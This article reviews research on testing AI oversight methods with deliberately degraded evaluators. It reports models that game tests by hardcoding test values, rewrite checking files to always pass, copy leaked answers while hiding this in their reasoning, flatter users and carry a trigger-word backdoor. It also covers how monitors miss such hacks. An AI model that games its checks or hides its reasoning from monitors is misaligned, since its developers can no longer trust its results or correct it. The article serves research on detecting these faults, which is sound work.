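# Testing AI oversight methods on judge weaknesses their developers have not seen

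## What is a deliberately degraded evaluator, and what is it for?

A deliberately degraded evaluator is an automated judge of a model's outputs to which researchers have given a known weakness. They then train a language model against that judge. If the training goes as planned, the model picks up the habit that the weakness rewards, and the researchers can describe its fault exactly. They use such models to test methods for finding faults in AI systems, since they already know which fault a method should find. Planted faults may not resemble those that arise by accident, and a method that developers have tuned on planted faults may do worse on accidental ones.

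An evaluator, or judge, is the program, model or person that scores a model's outputs in training or testing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the common arrangements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. This second model is called a reward model, and its score serves as the training reward. Some developers have an AI model compare the answers instead of people. For code and mathematics, developers often use a checker, such as a set of unit tests, which run code on given inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

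All of these stand in for a judgement that nobody can compute easily. Wang and colleagues write the shortfall as Δ = r* − r̃, where r* is the answer's worth to the developers and r̃ is the evaluator's score. Any practical evaluator has such a gap somewhere, and researchers make a degraded evaluator by widening the gap in a place they choose.

### How a scoring error becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning changes a model by scoring its attempts. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the coding experiments described below use, the model writes several answers to one prompt, the evaluator scores each of them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest form of this comparison as A = r − r̄, where r is the answer's score and r̄ is the group's average. Training makes the model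 more likely to write such an answer again if A is positive, and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose an evaluator scores eight programs written for the same task, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Two programs pass, so the average score is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each passing program +0.75 and each failing program −0.25. If one of the passing programs is wrong, and passes only because the tests don't cover its mistake, it still gets +0.75, because correctness affects the calculation only through the evaluator's score.

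The push is strongest when few answers in the group pass. GRPO often also divides A by the spread of scores in the group. Li and colleagues show that a wrong answer among k passing answers in a group of K then receives √((K−1)(K−k)/(Kk)). With sixteen answers, this is 3.75 if the wrong answer is the only one to pass, 1.68 if it is one of four, and zero if all sixteen pass. An evaluator's errors should therefore affect training most on hard problems, where correct answers are rare.

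It also matters whether an evaluator's errors repeat. Random scoring errors tend to average out over training, but a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes the result as a standing reward for that program on that task. The paper studies a natural evaluator weakness, meaning one that nobody planted and that turned up in use.

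This can lead to a habit of reward hacking, which means satisfying the evaluation signal without doing the intended task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses two yes-or-no rewards, a proxy reward that is used in training and a true reward that is not. It defines a hack as an attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

### An example: tests that appear in the prompt

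Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The prompt includes two tests, which check that the function returns 4 for [3, 9, 4] and 5 for [7, 1, 5]. The full evaluator runs these two tests and a hundred others that the model never receives. Researchers degrade the evaluator by switching off those hundred tests.

There are now two ways to earn the reward. A general program sorts the list and returns the second entry from the top. A hardcoded program checks whether the list is 3, 9, 4, returns 4 if so, and returns 5 otherwise. Both pass the two tests in the prompt, so the degraded evaluator gives them the same reward. On an easy task like this one, the model will mostly write the general program. On a hard task, most general attempts fail, the occasional hardcoded one passes, and the training algorithm strongly reinforces it. After enough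 tasks, the model may hardcode routinely. It is then a model variant, which is a model that researchers have trained against a degraded evaluator so that they know its fault. Much of the literature calls this a "model organism", as in the title of *How to train your model organism* (2026).

Published papers have used closely similar set-ups. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave a model short programming exercises from a public collection called MBPP. They put two tests in the prompt, rewarded the model for passing them, and held back a third to measure whether the code was general. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), a small coding model trained with its tests in the prompt reached a 92.0 per cent pass rate by copying those tests into its code.

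The researchers also need a control variant, which they train in the same way against the undamaged evaluator. In the example, the control starts from the same model and works through the same tasks for the same number of steps, but all the tests count. The researchers use it to measure false alarms, because a detector that flags the control as often as the faulty variant has not distinguished the two. Zhang's experiment is a good pattern for such a pair. Its two groups of training runs used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of compute, and differed only in the tests that determined the reward. One group used the original MBPP tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per task.

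A less closely matched control can make a method appear to work when it doesn't. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish the internal states of a "hack" model from those of a "control" model on identical prompts. They had fine-tuned the hack model on examples of reward hacking and the control on general instruction-following data. The datasets differ in more than hacking, so part of the classifier's score could come from detecting other effects of the training data.

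Finally, the researchers give both variants new problems and mix the solutions together. They run a monitor that gives each solution a suspicion score without access to information about which variant produced it, then compare the scores with the solutions' actual origins.

### Checking the answer key

A model trained against a degraded evaluator does not always learn to exploit it. Zhang trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps and found no sign of learned exploitation. The share of reward that went to wrong programs was at its long-run level almost from the start, and the untrained models already made the same errors. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to hack. Several of the others began to hack, two of them on most problems, but only when the researchers first fine-tuned them on worked solutions, about 1.2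 per cent of which contained hacks. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked even then. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports that eliciting the behaviour by reinforcement learning was harder than expected. Researchers therefore need to check that the training procedure has put the fault into the model before they use the variant as a test case.

The control variant also needs a careful answer key, because ordinary training can produce hacking too. For *X-Coder* (2026), researchers read 700 solutions from a model that had gone through ordinary reinforcement learning on code, and 60 of them contained a hacking pattern, mostly hardcoded sample answers. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test, so the pass rate barely reflected them. If a monitor flagged such a solution in a control variant, it would be right, but a careless answer key would count the flag as a false alarm.

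Hidden tests do not prove hardcoding either, because a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may simply have a bug, as Khalifa and colleagues point out. On ordinary coding problems, they had a language model check each solution for signs of hardcoding and compared its labels with human ones. Agreement beyond chance was between 0.60 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is decent, but some labels may still be wrong. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, combine hidden tests with language-model judges and a check for edits to the test files.

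### Reading a monitor's score

The usual measure of a monitor's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the monitor scores a random faulty case above a random clean one, with ties counting half. With 100 hardcoded solutions and 100 honest ones, there are 10,000 such pairs. If the hardcoded solution scores higher in 9,000 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison within each programming problem and then averages over problems, so a monitor gains nothing from recognising which problems are easy to cheat on.

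AUROC depends on what counts as faulty. An agent that deletes a failing test but still fails another has attempted a hack without succeeding. Jiang and colleagues found that, on problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained to recognise successful hacks scored only 0.133 to 0.650 at detecting attempts. A score below 0.5 means that the monitor tended to rate attempts as less suspicious than clean solutions. Monitors trained on attempts scored 0.962 to 0.998.

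The AUROC also doesn't show where to set the alarm. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as monitors on about 5,000 outputs. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 and flagged 3.5 per cent of clean outputs at a cut-off of 0.5. GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3 per cent of clean outputs at the same cut-off, even though its AUROC of 0.817 sounds usable. Anyone reading that many false alarms would soon stop, so the false-alarm rate should be reported with the AUROC.

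### Why researchers plant faults at all

Nobody knows in advance which faults a deployed model has, so when a search finds none, the result alone can't show whether the model is sound or the search missed something. Zhou and Tao (2026) found this problem in code generation, in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They trained models with a monitor's score as part of the training objective, and several runs of one configuration ended with a median score of zero. Some of these models rarely hacked and others hacked almost all the time, although the runs differed only in their random seed. Telling them apart required a separate check of their behaviour. Most monitors face less harsh conditions than being trained against, but a low reading is ambiguous under those conditions too.

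A planted fault removes the ambiguity, because researchers know it is there and can record a miss when a method fails to find it. By repeating the test, they can compare methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 models that carried 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An automated investigator with ordinary chat access named the right behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its runs. With a tool that generated varied text openings for the model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent. The researchers planted these behaviours by fine-tuning on example conversations or descriptive documents and did not use a degraded evaluator, but they too knew the right answer in advance.

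*AuditBench* tests audits, and the coding example above tests a monitor. Both are oversight methods, which are procedures for finding faults in a model. An audit investigates the model as a whole and ends in a claim about it. The auditor of the hardcoding model could write new coding problems, remove the tests from the prompt, see how the code changes, and conclude that the model hardcodes whenever it has tests to copy. A monitor scores one output or transcript at a time, usually with no chance to ask for another. Researchers therefore score an audit by how often it identifies the fault, and a monitor by how well it ranks the cases.

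### Skill or familiarity

A weakness family is a kind of evaluator weakness with one underlying cause, such as running too few tests or rewarding length. Researchers know how to plant a fair number of these families. A weakness instance is one specific member of a family. For example, an evaluator that runs too few tests might run only the two tests in the prompt, or only the first five of a longer list.

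Suppose developers test a monitor on hardcoding variants, adjust it to catch the cases it missed, and repeat. After some rounds, the monitor may amount to a search for values from the prompt that reappear in the code. It will score close to 1.0 on every variant of the visible-tests kind, but it may give no signal on a model that pads its essays because its judge rewarded length. We therefore can't tell from a high score on planted faults whether the monitor is good at finding faults or only familiar with the ones somebody planted. Quan and colleagues make the same point about existing collections of hacking examples, where a strong result on one is limited evidence about the next. The method of planting a fault can also mislead. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents about a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it.

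Researchers can use three safeguards, alone or in combination. Blinding means withholding facts about the variants that would let developers or auditors tailor their work to the answer. Holding out divides the weakness families into development families, which developers may see and tune on, and held-out families, which the test organisers use only for the final score. Rotation replaces the held-out families between evaluation rounds, because developers can learn about a family from earlier scores even if they never see a variant.

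## Which judge weaknesses do researchers know how to plant?

Test organisers can hold out a family of judge weaknesses only if someone knows how to plant it. Seven families recur in the literature: a preference for surface features, a preference for agreement with the user, incomplete checks, graders that the model can alter, leaked answers, information missing from the judge's input, and judges too weak to recognise that a convincing answer is wrong. They differ in how readily a model learns to exploit them and in how easily researchers can tell exploits from legitimate work.

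### Surface preferences

An evaluator has a surface preference if it rewards a feature of the text that has little to do with quality, such as length, layout or a particular word. This is the easiest kind of weakness to plant, because a researcher only has to add a condition to the scoring code. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted two such preferences in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. Their coding evaluator gave full reward to any program that passed its tests or contained the keyword "else". Their mathematics evaluator accepted the correct answer or any negative number.

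Researchers trained one model with the loophole and another without it, and kept training the first until it earned more reward than the second. Under the keyword rule, models padded their programs with pointless "else" statements, and the smallest model stopped writing out its reasoning. In mathematics, models worked through the problem much as before and put a minus sign in front of the result. The researchers labelled these hacks by scoring each answer again with the loophole closed. A text search would catch the keyword hack if the searcher knew the keyword. The minus sign is harder to catch for a monitor that reads the reasoning, because almost all of it looks normal.

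School of Reward Hacks is a larger collection of crude metrics. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes it as a set of tasks that a model completes in a single reply. Each prompt states how the answer will be graded, using a method that is easy to exploit. One prompt asks for a thank-you note and states that the score depends on the number of phrases like "grateful". According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a judge of these tasks receives the metric, the obvious cheat, an example answer that uses the cheat and an example honest answer. A language model can label new answers cheaply by comparing them with these examples.

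Training on the dataset plants a habit by showing the model examples of it. Khalifa and colleagues note that most of these examples are hacks somebody chose, so the model does not have to discover them itself. Researchers who use the dataset as a test also need a baseline, because Khursheed and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, often hacked these tasks before any training that rewarded hacking. This is unsurprising, since a user who says that the score depends on certain phrases has arguably asked for them.

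Existing reward models have surface preferences too. In RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, every correct mathematics answer appears in a box and every wrong one under an "Answer" heading. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two layouts, and accuracy at picking the correct answer fell in one case from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests for similar sensitivities under ten kinds of change, including odd spacing around punctuation. Researchers who want to plant more surface preferences can therefore copy many from existing reward models, and one project has already taught a single model dozens of reward-model biases.

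### Agreement with the user

A researcher can plant a preference for agreement by training a reward model on pairs of answers in which the one that shares the user's opinion is always labeled as better. If a user says that a bridge opened in 1932, when it opened in 1937, and asks for confirmation, the reward model gives "yes" the higher score. A model trained on those scores should learn to agree with whatever view the prompt expresses.

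A single transcript may not reveal this habit, because users are often right and agreement is then the correct answer. The clearest sign is that the model changes its answer when someone changes the user's stated view. An auditor can run that comparison, but a monitor with only one transcript can't. Researchers also need questions with known answers to tell flattery from honest agreement.

*HARVE* (2026) provides a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each containing a good response and a hacked one. One of its five categories fits this family: the hacked response agrees too much with the user or omits a needed caveat. The benchmark tests reward models but does not include any model trained on their rewards. The flattering models in *AuditBench* learned to flatter from example conversations and documents rather than from a reward.

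### Incomplete checks and graders the model can alter

The coding task with two tests in the prompt is an example of an incomplete check. A detector can look for test values copied into the code or for failures on hidden tests, although an ordinary bug can also make code fail hidden tests.

ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks, avoids that ambiguity. Its tests were changed to contradict the task, so a program can pass only by cheating. Khursheed and colleagues used it to measure gpt-oss-20b before and after reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacks. On the benchmark's shorter problems, the hack rate rose from 3 per cent to 38 per cent. Zhang's small models, by contrast, did not learn to exploit an incomplete test suite, so this family, though easy to set up, does not always produce a usable variant.

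A model has a more direct shortcut when it can alter its grader. Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code around the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and another with the function that checks the answer. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 43, the model can solve the puzzle by writing 8 × 5 + 3. It can also cheat by changing the target to 16 and writing 3 + 5 + 8, or by rewriting the checking function so that it always returns "True". The training reward depends on the edited files, while a separate check against the original puzzle shows whether the model solved it.

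Two of the trained models hacked the puzzles in different ways. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with reinforcement learning alone, hacked 60.7 per cent of them, always by moving the target. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was first fine-tuned on worked solutions that included a few hacks, hacked 96.3 per cent, always by altering the checking file. A detector that monitored only the checking file would catch every hack by the larger model and none by the smaller one, although both models exploited the same weakness.

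Every hack here requires an edit, so comparing both files with the originals catches all of them. This makes the answer key exact, but it also makes these hacks easier to detect than subtler exploits would be. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that their hacks are overt and finish within a single turn, and that the design leaves out exploits spread over a long task.

The habit also spread beyond the puzzles. The researchers gave the trained models HumanEval, a set of ordinary function-writing problems, and used a language model to flag hardcoded solutions. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share flagged rose from 4 per cent before training to 41 per cent after. Hardcoding is typically a symptom of incomplete checks, but here it followed training on a grader the models could alter.

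### Leaked answers

A model can also earn its reward by copying an answer it finds in the prompt. In the mathematics version, Wang and colleagues put the correct answer before each question, disguised as the problem's identification number. The evaluator checked only the final answer, so copying the number earned the same reward as solving the problem. In the coding version, they placed a solution openly in the prompt and told the model not to cheat and to admit any use of the solution.

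To label the hacks, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. A model that solved the problem should still answer correctly, while a model that copied the hint should fail. This test is stricter than removing the hint, but it requires running the model again, so a monitor that receives only a finished transcript can't use it.

A model's written reasoning can hide the fact that it copied a hinted answer. In one example, the model reached a wrong intermediate result and then switched to the hinted answer as if it had corrected itself. Wang and colleagues therefore cut the reasoning short at several points, forced the model to answer, and measured how often the early answer earned the reward. A model that relies on the hint can give the rewarded answer almost immediately, while a model that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning first.

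They also varied how hard the leak was to use, for example by replacing 12 with 3 × 3 + 3. Models needed more training steps to exploit hints that took one, two or three steps of arithmetic, but all ended near full reward. A monitor that read the reasoning did better on the more complicated hints because the model had to write out the calculation, so the hint that models learned most easily was among the harder ones for the monitor to catch.

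### Information missing from the judge's input

A capable judge can still fail if it lacks information it needs, such as a source document, the developer's standing instructions or a log of the model's actions. Researchers can plant this weakness simply by deleting a field from the judge's prompt. A model trained against a judge without the log might learn to report work it never did. Two studies from October 2026 measured how much judges miss when they lack such information, but neither trained a model against those judges.

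In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho ran the same judges with and without the material that an answer had to respect. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost. The judge found no fault with this reply in three attempts without the passages, but when it was given them, it pointed to a price range in the first passage.

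Three judges assessed a collection of factual claims. Their balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it passes, so 0.5 is chance. The judges' prices differed by a factor of ten or more, so using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document.

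Kumar and colleagues also had models revise their answers on the judge's advice. A program counted how many checkable requirements, such as a word limit, each of 1,080 responses met. When the judge received only the response, revision lowered the share of requirements met by 14.5 percentage points. It fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that the first draft had met. Models that were only told to revise, with no advice, gained 2.5 points. In a smaller run where the judge received the user's request without the formatting requirements, the loss was 8.0 points. Because revision does not update the model, these losses show which way a judge's errors push an answer, but not what habits a model would learn from training.

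Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, studied judges that see a system's outputs but have no information about the system itself. They tampered with one part of a deployed system at a time, such as its model, system prompt or tools. On average, rule-based scoring accepted 88.6 per cent of the tampered outputs, an 8-billion-parameter judge 89.3 per cent, and GPT-5-nano 94.1 per cent. But the stronger judges also accepted more outputs from the untouched system. The gap between acceptance rates for untouched and tampered outputs was 9.0 percentage points for the rules, 10.6 for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano, so stronger judges were not steadily worse at telling the two apart. Some tampering hardly changed the outputs, so no judge that saw only outputs could have detected it.

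The most worrying case Su and colleagues tested was an instruction that took effect only when the user's message contained a trigger word. A Qwen2.5-7B system tampered with in this way made the same decisions as the untouched one on the ordinary test questions, but 81 per cent of its outputs were harmful on 58 questions with the trigger. Su and colleagues detected the change by comparing a digital fingerprint of each component with that of the declared version, which requires access to the system.

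### Judges that cannot verify a convincing wrong answer

Researchers may not have to degrade a judge that is already weak. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without a reference solution. The model wrote four answers to each problem. Training then made it more likely to write answers like those the judge had accepted and less likely to write answers like those it had rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only for measurement.

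The judge's pass rate is p = a·t + (1 − a)·f, where a is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Before training, a was 0.209, t was 0.964 and f was 0.651, so p was 0.716. After two rounds, the pass rate averaged 0.938 over three runs while accuracy stayed at about 0.20, because the model had become better at writing wrong answers that the judge accepted.

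The formula also limits the gap between pass rate and accuracy to at most 1 − a, so the model can exploit the judge most when it usually fails. Zhou created that condition by suppressing the model's written reasoning. With reasoning restored, accuracy before training was 0.76 to 0.88, and the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. The large effect appeared in a deliberately difficult setting, though models often train on problems they mostly fail.

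Zhou's control replaced the judge's verdict with a check against the correct answer and left the rest of the training unchanged. Accuracy rose by about three points and the gap stayed flat, which suggests the judge was the cause. Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The share rose from 48.0 to 56.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 76.4 to 91.8 per cent for Gemma 3 12B.

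A text-based detector has little to find in these answers. They contain no favoured keyword and involve no edited file, and the wrong ones that the judge accepted became shorter and stayed tidy, with errors in the arithmetic. The judge accepted only 1.2 per cent of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, against 71.9 per cent when the prompt only told it to recompute. This method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. In a coding experiment, telling a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to write its own answer first made it slightly worse.

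When Zhou used Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, the pass rate clearly rose in only three of five runs. To find out which variants have the fault, researchers need an answer key that the judge lacks.

### Which families are easy to plant?

In the table, a weakness is "easy" to plant if a small change creates it, at least one experiment produced a model that exploits it, and a mostly automatic check can label the exploits. It is "hard" if any of these conditions is missing or unproven. "Not yet planted" means none of the studies above trained a model on such a weakness, though examples may exist elsewhere.

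| Weakness family | How to plant it | Trace for a detector | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface preferences | Add a condition to the scoring rule | The rewarded feature appears in the output | Easy |
| Agreement with the user | Reward answers that share the user's view | The answer changes when the user's view changes | Hard |
| Incomplete checks | Switch off some tests | Test values in the code, failures on hidden tests | Easy |
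| A grader the model can alter | Let the model edit the checking files | Edited files | Easy |
| Leaked answers | Put the answer in the prompt or a nearby file | A wrong hint leads to a wrong answer | Easy |
| Missing information | Remove documents, instructions or logs from the judge's input | A conflict with the missing material, often invisible in the output | Hard |
| A judge too weak to verify | Train on its verdicts without a reference answer | Disagreement with an independent solution | Easy with exact answers, hard without |
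| Exploits spread over many steps | Reward the end result of a long task | Each step may look harmless | Not yet planted |
| Flaws that pay only in combination | Require two separate exploits for one reward | Each exploit alone earns nothing | Not yet planted |

### Why the list leans towards simple weaknesses

A researcher can write each weakness in the easy rows in a few lines, train a model on it in a short run, and label the results with a program. Weaknesses that don't meet all three conditions are less likely to be on the list.

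If a model must learn to exploit a planted weakness quickly, researchers cannot use a weakness that the model rarely finds by chance. In group-based training such as GRPO, training can reinforce a hack only if at least one answer in the group contains it. If 10 per cent of attempts contain a hack, about 81 per cent of groups of sixteen include at least one. At 0.1 per cent of attempts, only 1.6 per cent of groups do. Hacks that require two tricks in the same answer are rarer still. If the tricks are independent and each appears in 1 per cent of attempts, about 15 per cent of groups contain the first trick, but only 0.16 per cent contain an answer with both.

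*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar effect in models that had no training on the task. The researchers placed a file with the solution to a word puzzle at six levels of difficulty, from openly accessible to encrypted and deeply buried. The models cheated less often as the file became harder to find. Two of the five cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. A team that wanted a cheating model would naturally choose the open file.

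The definition of hacking can also affect which weaknesses get selected. Wang and colleagues counted a model as hacking only once its reward had overtaken that of the model trained without loopholes. This is a sensible way to ensure that the fault is present, but it would probably miss a weakness that raises reward slowly or on only a few tasks. Researchers can speed up learning by first showing the model examples of the hack, as Khalifa and colleagues did, but this teaches it a particular way to cheat.

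Automatic labelling is easier for tasks with an exact answer. Khalifa and colleagues chose an arithmetic game partly because a program can easily check the true result, whereas checking it in realistic agent tasks takes a lot of work and is open to dispute. Wang and colleagues concede that their loopholes are simpler than real ones, and that the keyword rule often produced programs that made little logical sense, which helped the monitors.

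Researchers have planted only a few context-dependent weaknesses. Wang and colleagues planted a leak in only about a quarter of their mathematics problems, and the model learned to use it where it appeared. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded answers to harmful requests only when the request took the form of a mathematics problem, and penalised them otherwise. After 60 training steps, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of new requests in that form, up from 8 per cent, while the rate on plain requests barely rose. In both experiments the researchers chose the condition themselves, so a program could check whether each prompt met it. A program could not do this for a judge that is too lenient with confident medical advice only when the patient's history is long and contradictory. Somebody with medical training would have to read the cases to label them.

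## How does an oversight method become tuned to planted weaknesses?

Training examples, an auditor's prior knowledge or expectations, and developers' choices between versions can each tune an oversight method to the weaknesses that researchers usually plant. This can happen even when everyone involved works honestly.

### Training a detector on labelled variants

The most direct way is to train the detector on planted faults. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the copies. With the adapter attached, a copy should describe its own behaviour when asked. Because the researchers knew what each copy had learned, they could train the adapter to produce the correct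 description.

The adapter generalised beyond its training examples. On AuditBench, whose models its training did not include, an investigator with the adapter found the right behaviour in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool. The size of that lead is uncertain, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for their best tool after correcting a data error and retraining some of the models.

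The adapter also tended to describe behaviours from its training set when Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models that had none of them, especially the original base model. Its rate of correctly describing one group of harmful AuditBench behaviours fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent when the researchers added a category of harmless behaviours to the training set. They suspect that so many harmless examples had biased it towards harmless answers.

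More variety in the training examples helped, but only up to a point on AuditBench. In a version built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the researchers raised the number of behaviour categories from one to seven. On new behaviours from the same collection, the share of correct descriptions rose from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9 per cent with one category to 10.0 per cent with five, then levelled off. A team that tested only on its own collection would have missed this plateau.

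One test was closely related to degraded evaluators. The researchers attached the adapter to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of these biases, compared with two without it. But the answers never stated the common aim of exploiting them, which is to score well with the reward model. Each label used to train the adapter had described a single behaviour, and its answers followed the same form.

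### What the auditor knows or expects

An auditor who knows what colleagues usually plant can succeed by guessing. In AuditBench, the investigator submits ten predictions about each model and succeeds if any of them is right. Somebody with the list of fourteen planted behaviours could name ten at random, without questioning the model, and would succeed 71 per cent of the time (10/14), which is more often than with any tool in the benchmark.

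Nothing suggests that the automated investigator had a list of the planted weaknesses, but anyone who helped to build the benchmark does. Sheshadri and colleagues note that researchers cannot rerun a human auditing game once the participants have learned the answer. Vaguer knowledge also helps. A person who has read about reward hacking will check early for hardcoded tests, flattery and padded answers, because those are the faults that people plant. When the weaknesses are planted, this prior knowledge looks like skill at finding them. Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure how much it contributes, so the size of the effect is unclear.

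The same study did find that expectations can lead an investigator astray. Some investigators received summaries from Petri, an open-source tool in which one model tests the target in invented scenarios and another scores the conversations. Petri's default scenarios mostly give the target chances to commit serious sabotage. Investigators with the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The success rate was 30.9 per cent with the summaries and 35.5 per cent without. For one model, the summaries plainly described enthusiasm that grew during the conversation, but investigators mistook this for sycophancy, a much more familiar fault, and missed the planted behaviour.

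An auditor that is a language model may learn about planted weaknesses from published variants in its own training data. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and training data, which include 40,000 synthetic documents for each behaviour. These documents describe a fictional model called PRISM-4, and the target is given the same name during an audit. A later language model trained on these documents might guess one of the fourteen behaviours from the name alone.

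An investigator model might remember the benchmark's planted behaviours from its training data, though this effect has not been measured. The original results are probably safe from it, because Anthropic released the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, in October 2025, four months before the benchmark appeared. If a developer swaps in a newer investigator and gets a higher score, the gain could come from better auditing or from memory, and it is harder to tell which. Renaming the fictional model would remove the most obvious cue, but the investigator could still favour the fourteen behaviours.

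### Choosing versions by their score

Even a method that isn't trained on planted faults has settings, which developers usually choose by testing. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues set aside twelve development models, which covered six of the fourteen behaviours. They tried nine strengths for a tool that pushes a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers, and chose 0.75. They also tried eleven cut-offs for a filter on another tool and fifteen for a third, and dropped a group of variations that did poorly. This tuning was reasonable, because the raw output of some tools was too long and noisy to use, but each choice fits the tools a little more closely to those twelve models.

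All twelve models had gone through the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with this training, the five tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent when the behaviour came from documents, and hardly changed it when the behaviour came from demonstrations. On models with the tougher training, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Tuning may explain part of this reversal, but the tools might fail on models with the tougher training at any setting.

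Researchers also choose which variants count. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a screening of thirteen AuditBench models under preregistered rules, which the researchers had recorded in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary model, with the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed, and the detection method worked on all seven. Without preregistration, a reader could wonder whether the researchers had dropped the models on which the method failed. The perfect result still applies only to variants that show their fault strongly.

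### How much luck can add

Suppose developers try twenty versions of a monitor on four development families. Every version has a true mean detection rate of 0.50 across all possible families, so none is better overall than another. But each version's detection rate varies between families with a standard deviation of 0.20, so its average over four families has a standard error of 0.20/√4 = 0.10.

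The developers keep the version with the highest average. If the twenty averages are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10, the highest should be about 0.50 + 1.87 × 0.10 = 0.69, because the largest of twenty draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. On new families, the chosen version's expected rate returns to 0.50. The developers ran every test properly and reported a rate they had measured, but 19 percentage points of it came from choosing the highest scorer. With a hundred versions, the highest score would be about 0.75.

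The calculation assumes that the versions' scores are independent and roughly normal, that new families come from the same population as the four development families, and that each family has enough cases to measure its rate exactly. With few cases per family, sampling error would raise the winner's score further. If the new families are harder than the old ones, the rate will fall below 0.50.

The least realistic assumption is that the versions' scores are independent, since most versions of a monitor are small edits of one another and tend to succeed on the same families. If the scores of any two versions have correlation ρ, the winner's expected advantage is multiplied by √(1−ρ). Its expected score is then about 0.63 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.58 at 0.8. But the scores still depend on luck in the choice of families. If the four development families happen to be easy, every version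 scores too high, and comparing the versions won't reveal it.

Usually some versions are better than others, so selection does some good. Suppose the true rates vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, as large as the standard error, and the scores are otherwise independent. The top scorer of twenty versions would then score about 0.76 in development and 0.63 on new families, so half of the apparent gain would be real. Its development scores alone can't show how much of the gain is real, so the developers need to test it on families that played no part in the choice.

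### Automated search against the score

A team of AI agents can try hundreds of versions of a method, while a person may tire after twenty. Two studies that Anthropic published in 2026 show what happens when agents search for a high score at that scale. The studies are only indirect evidence about oversight methods, because the agents were improving ways to train models, not detectors. The results are also mixed, with some of the methods carrying over well.

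In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weak one. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered, where 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it matched a model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences after five days and 800 hours of combined work.

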